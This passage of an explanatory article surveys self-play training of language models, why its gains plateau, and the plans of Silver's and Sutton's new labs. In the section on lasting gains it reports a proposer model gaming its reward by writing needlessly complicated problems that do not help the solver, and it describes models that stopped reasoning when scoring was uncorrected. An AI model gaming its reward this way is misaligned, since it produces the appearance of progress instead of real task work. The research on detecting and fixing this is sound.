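In self-play, a win doesn't always indicate good play, because one role can have an advantage, as the first player does in noughts and crosses. To correct for this, the average result for each role is subtracted from the score. If the first player averages +0.4, a win in that role counts as +0.6, while a win for the second player, who averages −0.4, counts as +1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and left the space for it empty.

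A model can also stop learning from self-play once it masters a game. In noughts and crosses, for example, perfect play always leads to a draw, so the results give the model no further training signal.

### How long the gains last

R-Zero's gains usually last about three rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that its performance then levels off or falls back towards the base model's. The questions still look different, but they increasingly test the same few skills. A fix aimed at this problem kept the model improving for five rounds.

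*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also found that the variety of problems stops growing early, about when the solver's progress slows. Standard measures of variety miss this because they compare the words in the questions. The paper suggests that games are less vulnerable because their rules limit what players can do, while questions in ordinary language have no comparable limits.

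A proposer can also exploit its reward by writing artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) attributes the plateaus in long training runs to this behavior. To prevent it, the paper gives the model a third role as a guide, which scores each new problem on how natural it is and how closely it relates to a set of unsolved target problems.

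In Lean, this method was still producing gains after 200 rounds, the longest such run among these studies. By then a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts at each. The comparison probably favours the small model, because its training was directed at the targets. The small model had also trained extensively on formal proofs before self-play began, and it had targets to guide it, which Absolute Zero's proposer lacked.

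Outside mathematics and code, researchers have often brought back human text to keep the problems varied. In *SCOPE* (2026), the proposer bases each task on a source document, and a fixed copy of the original model checks the result. Without these checks, the proposer wrote generic tasks unrelated to the document. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses no human-written questions to train models to search for information. It reports matching strong supervised systems, though the answers still come from text the model looks up.

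Even valid problems can stop being useful. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once the model has learned what it can from its own problems, further training acts like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own outputs.

### All of them begin with pretrained models

Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPIRAL all start from pretrained language models, so "zero data", like the "Zero" in R1-Zero, refers only to the training after pretraining.

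Pretraining makes the first round possible. A program that picked each character at random from a set of 100 would type Absolute Zero's starting example, the 17-character "def f(x):return x", about once in 10^34 attempts. Many other short programs are valid, but useful ones would still be extremely rare. A pretrained model writes useful programs easily, so it can earn rewards from the start.

### Learning mainly from experience

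David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton want AI to depend much less on human data. In their essay *The Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from what happens when they act. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, they expect this experience eventually to far exceed the human data used to train today's systems. Agents would keep learning for months or years and use internal simulations, called world models, to predict the results of their actions. The essay does not present a system that learns this way.

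Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's $1.1 billion seed round in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion, was the largest ever in Europe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company's investors Huang and Lin describe a system that would discover everything from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, with "No pre-training". This is still an intention, and news coverage up to September 2026 describes the company's funding, computing and staff but no working system or experimental results.

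Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026. The Indian Express article *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture* reports that they want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. It would learn without storing or replaying data, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which trained repeatedly on its saved games.

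Oak Lab's founders would not accept self-written problems as a substitute for experience. On the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this "big world hypothesis" to a 2024 paper by the founders.

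More of Oak Lab's programme is public than Ineffable's, but the programme is still mostly a plan. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises a talk in which Sutton proposed an agent whose parts all learn continually, with a separately adjusted learning rate for every weight. The agent would also keep forming its own abstract concepts. Sutton acknowledged that for some steps he had many ideas but no specific proposal. One component that already exists is continual backpropagation, which he and colleagues published in 2024. It keeps a network able to learn by regularly resetting a few of its little-used units.

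### The case for starting with human text

Many researchers at the leading companies still expect language models to go much further. One is Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), an essay responding to Sutton, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argues that animals don't start from nothing, because evolution has already equipped them, and that pretraining on human text is a crude but practical substitute for that inheritance.

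Silver accepts the practical point. In a Wired interview relayed in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable source that never runs out. He disagrees with the language-model developers about what happens after the shortcut.

Sutton made a harsher criticism in June 2026, when he said that generative AI is incapable of real discovery because it only imitates its data and can't evaluate its own outputs. The point about evaluation is a reasonable objection to R-Zero, whose labels come from the model itself, but it applies less to systems that check their work with Python or Lean. The claim about discovery is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's unit-distance result from a month earlier.

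Starting without human text would also bring back the exploration problem that stopped MuZero in *Montezuma's Revenge* and AlphaStar when it trained without human replays. A fast simulator helped in Generals.io, but an agent learning in the physical world can't speed up its experience that way.
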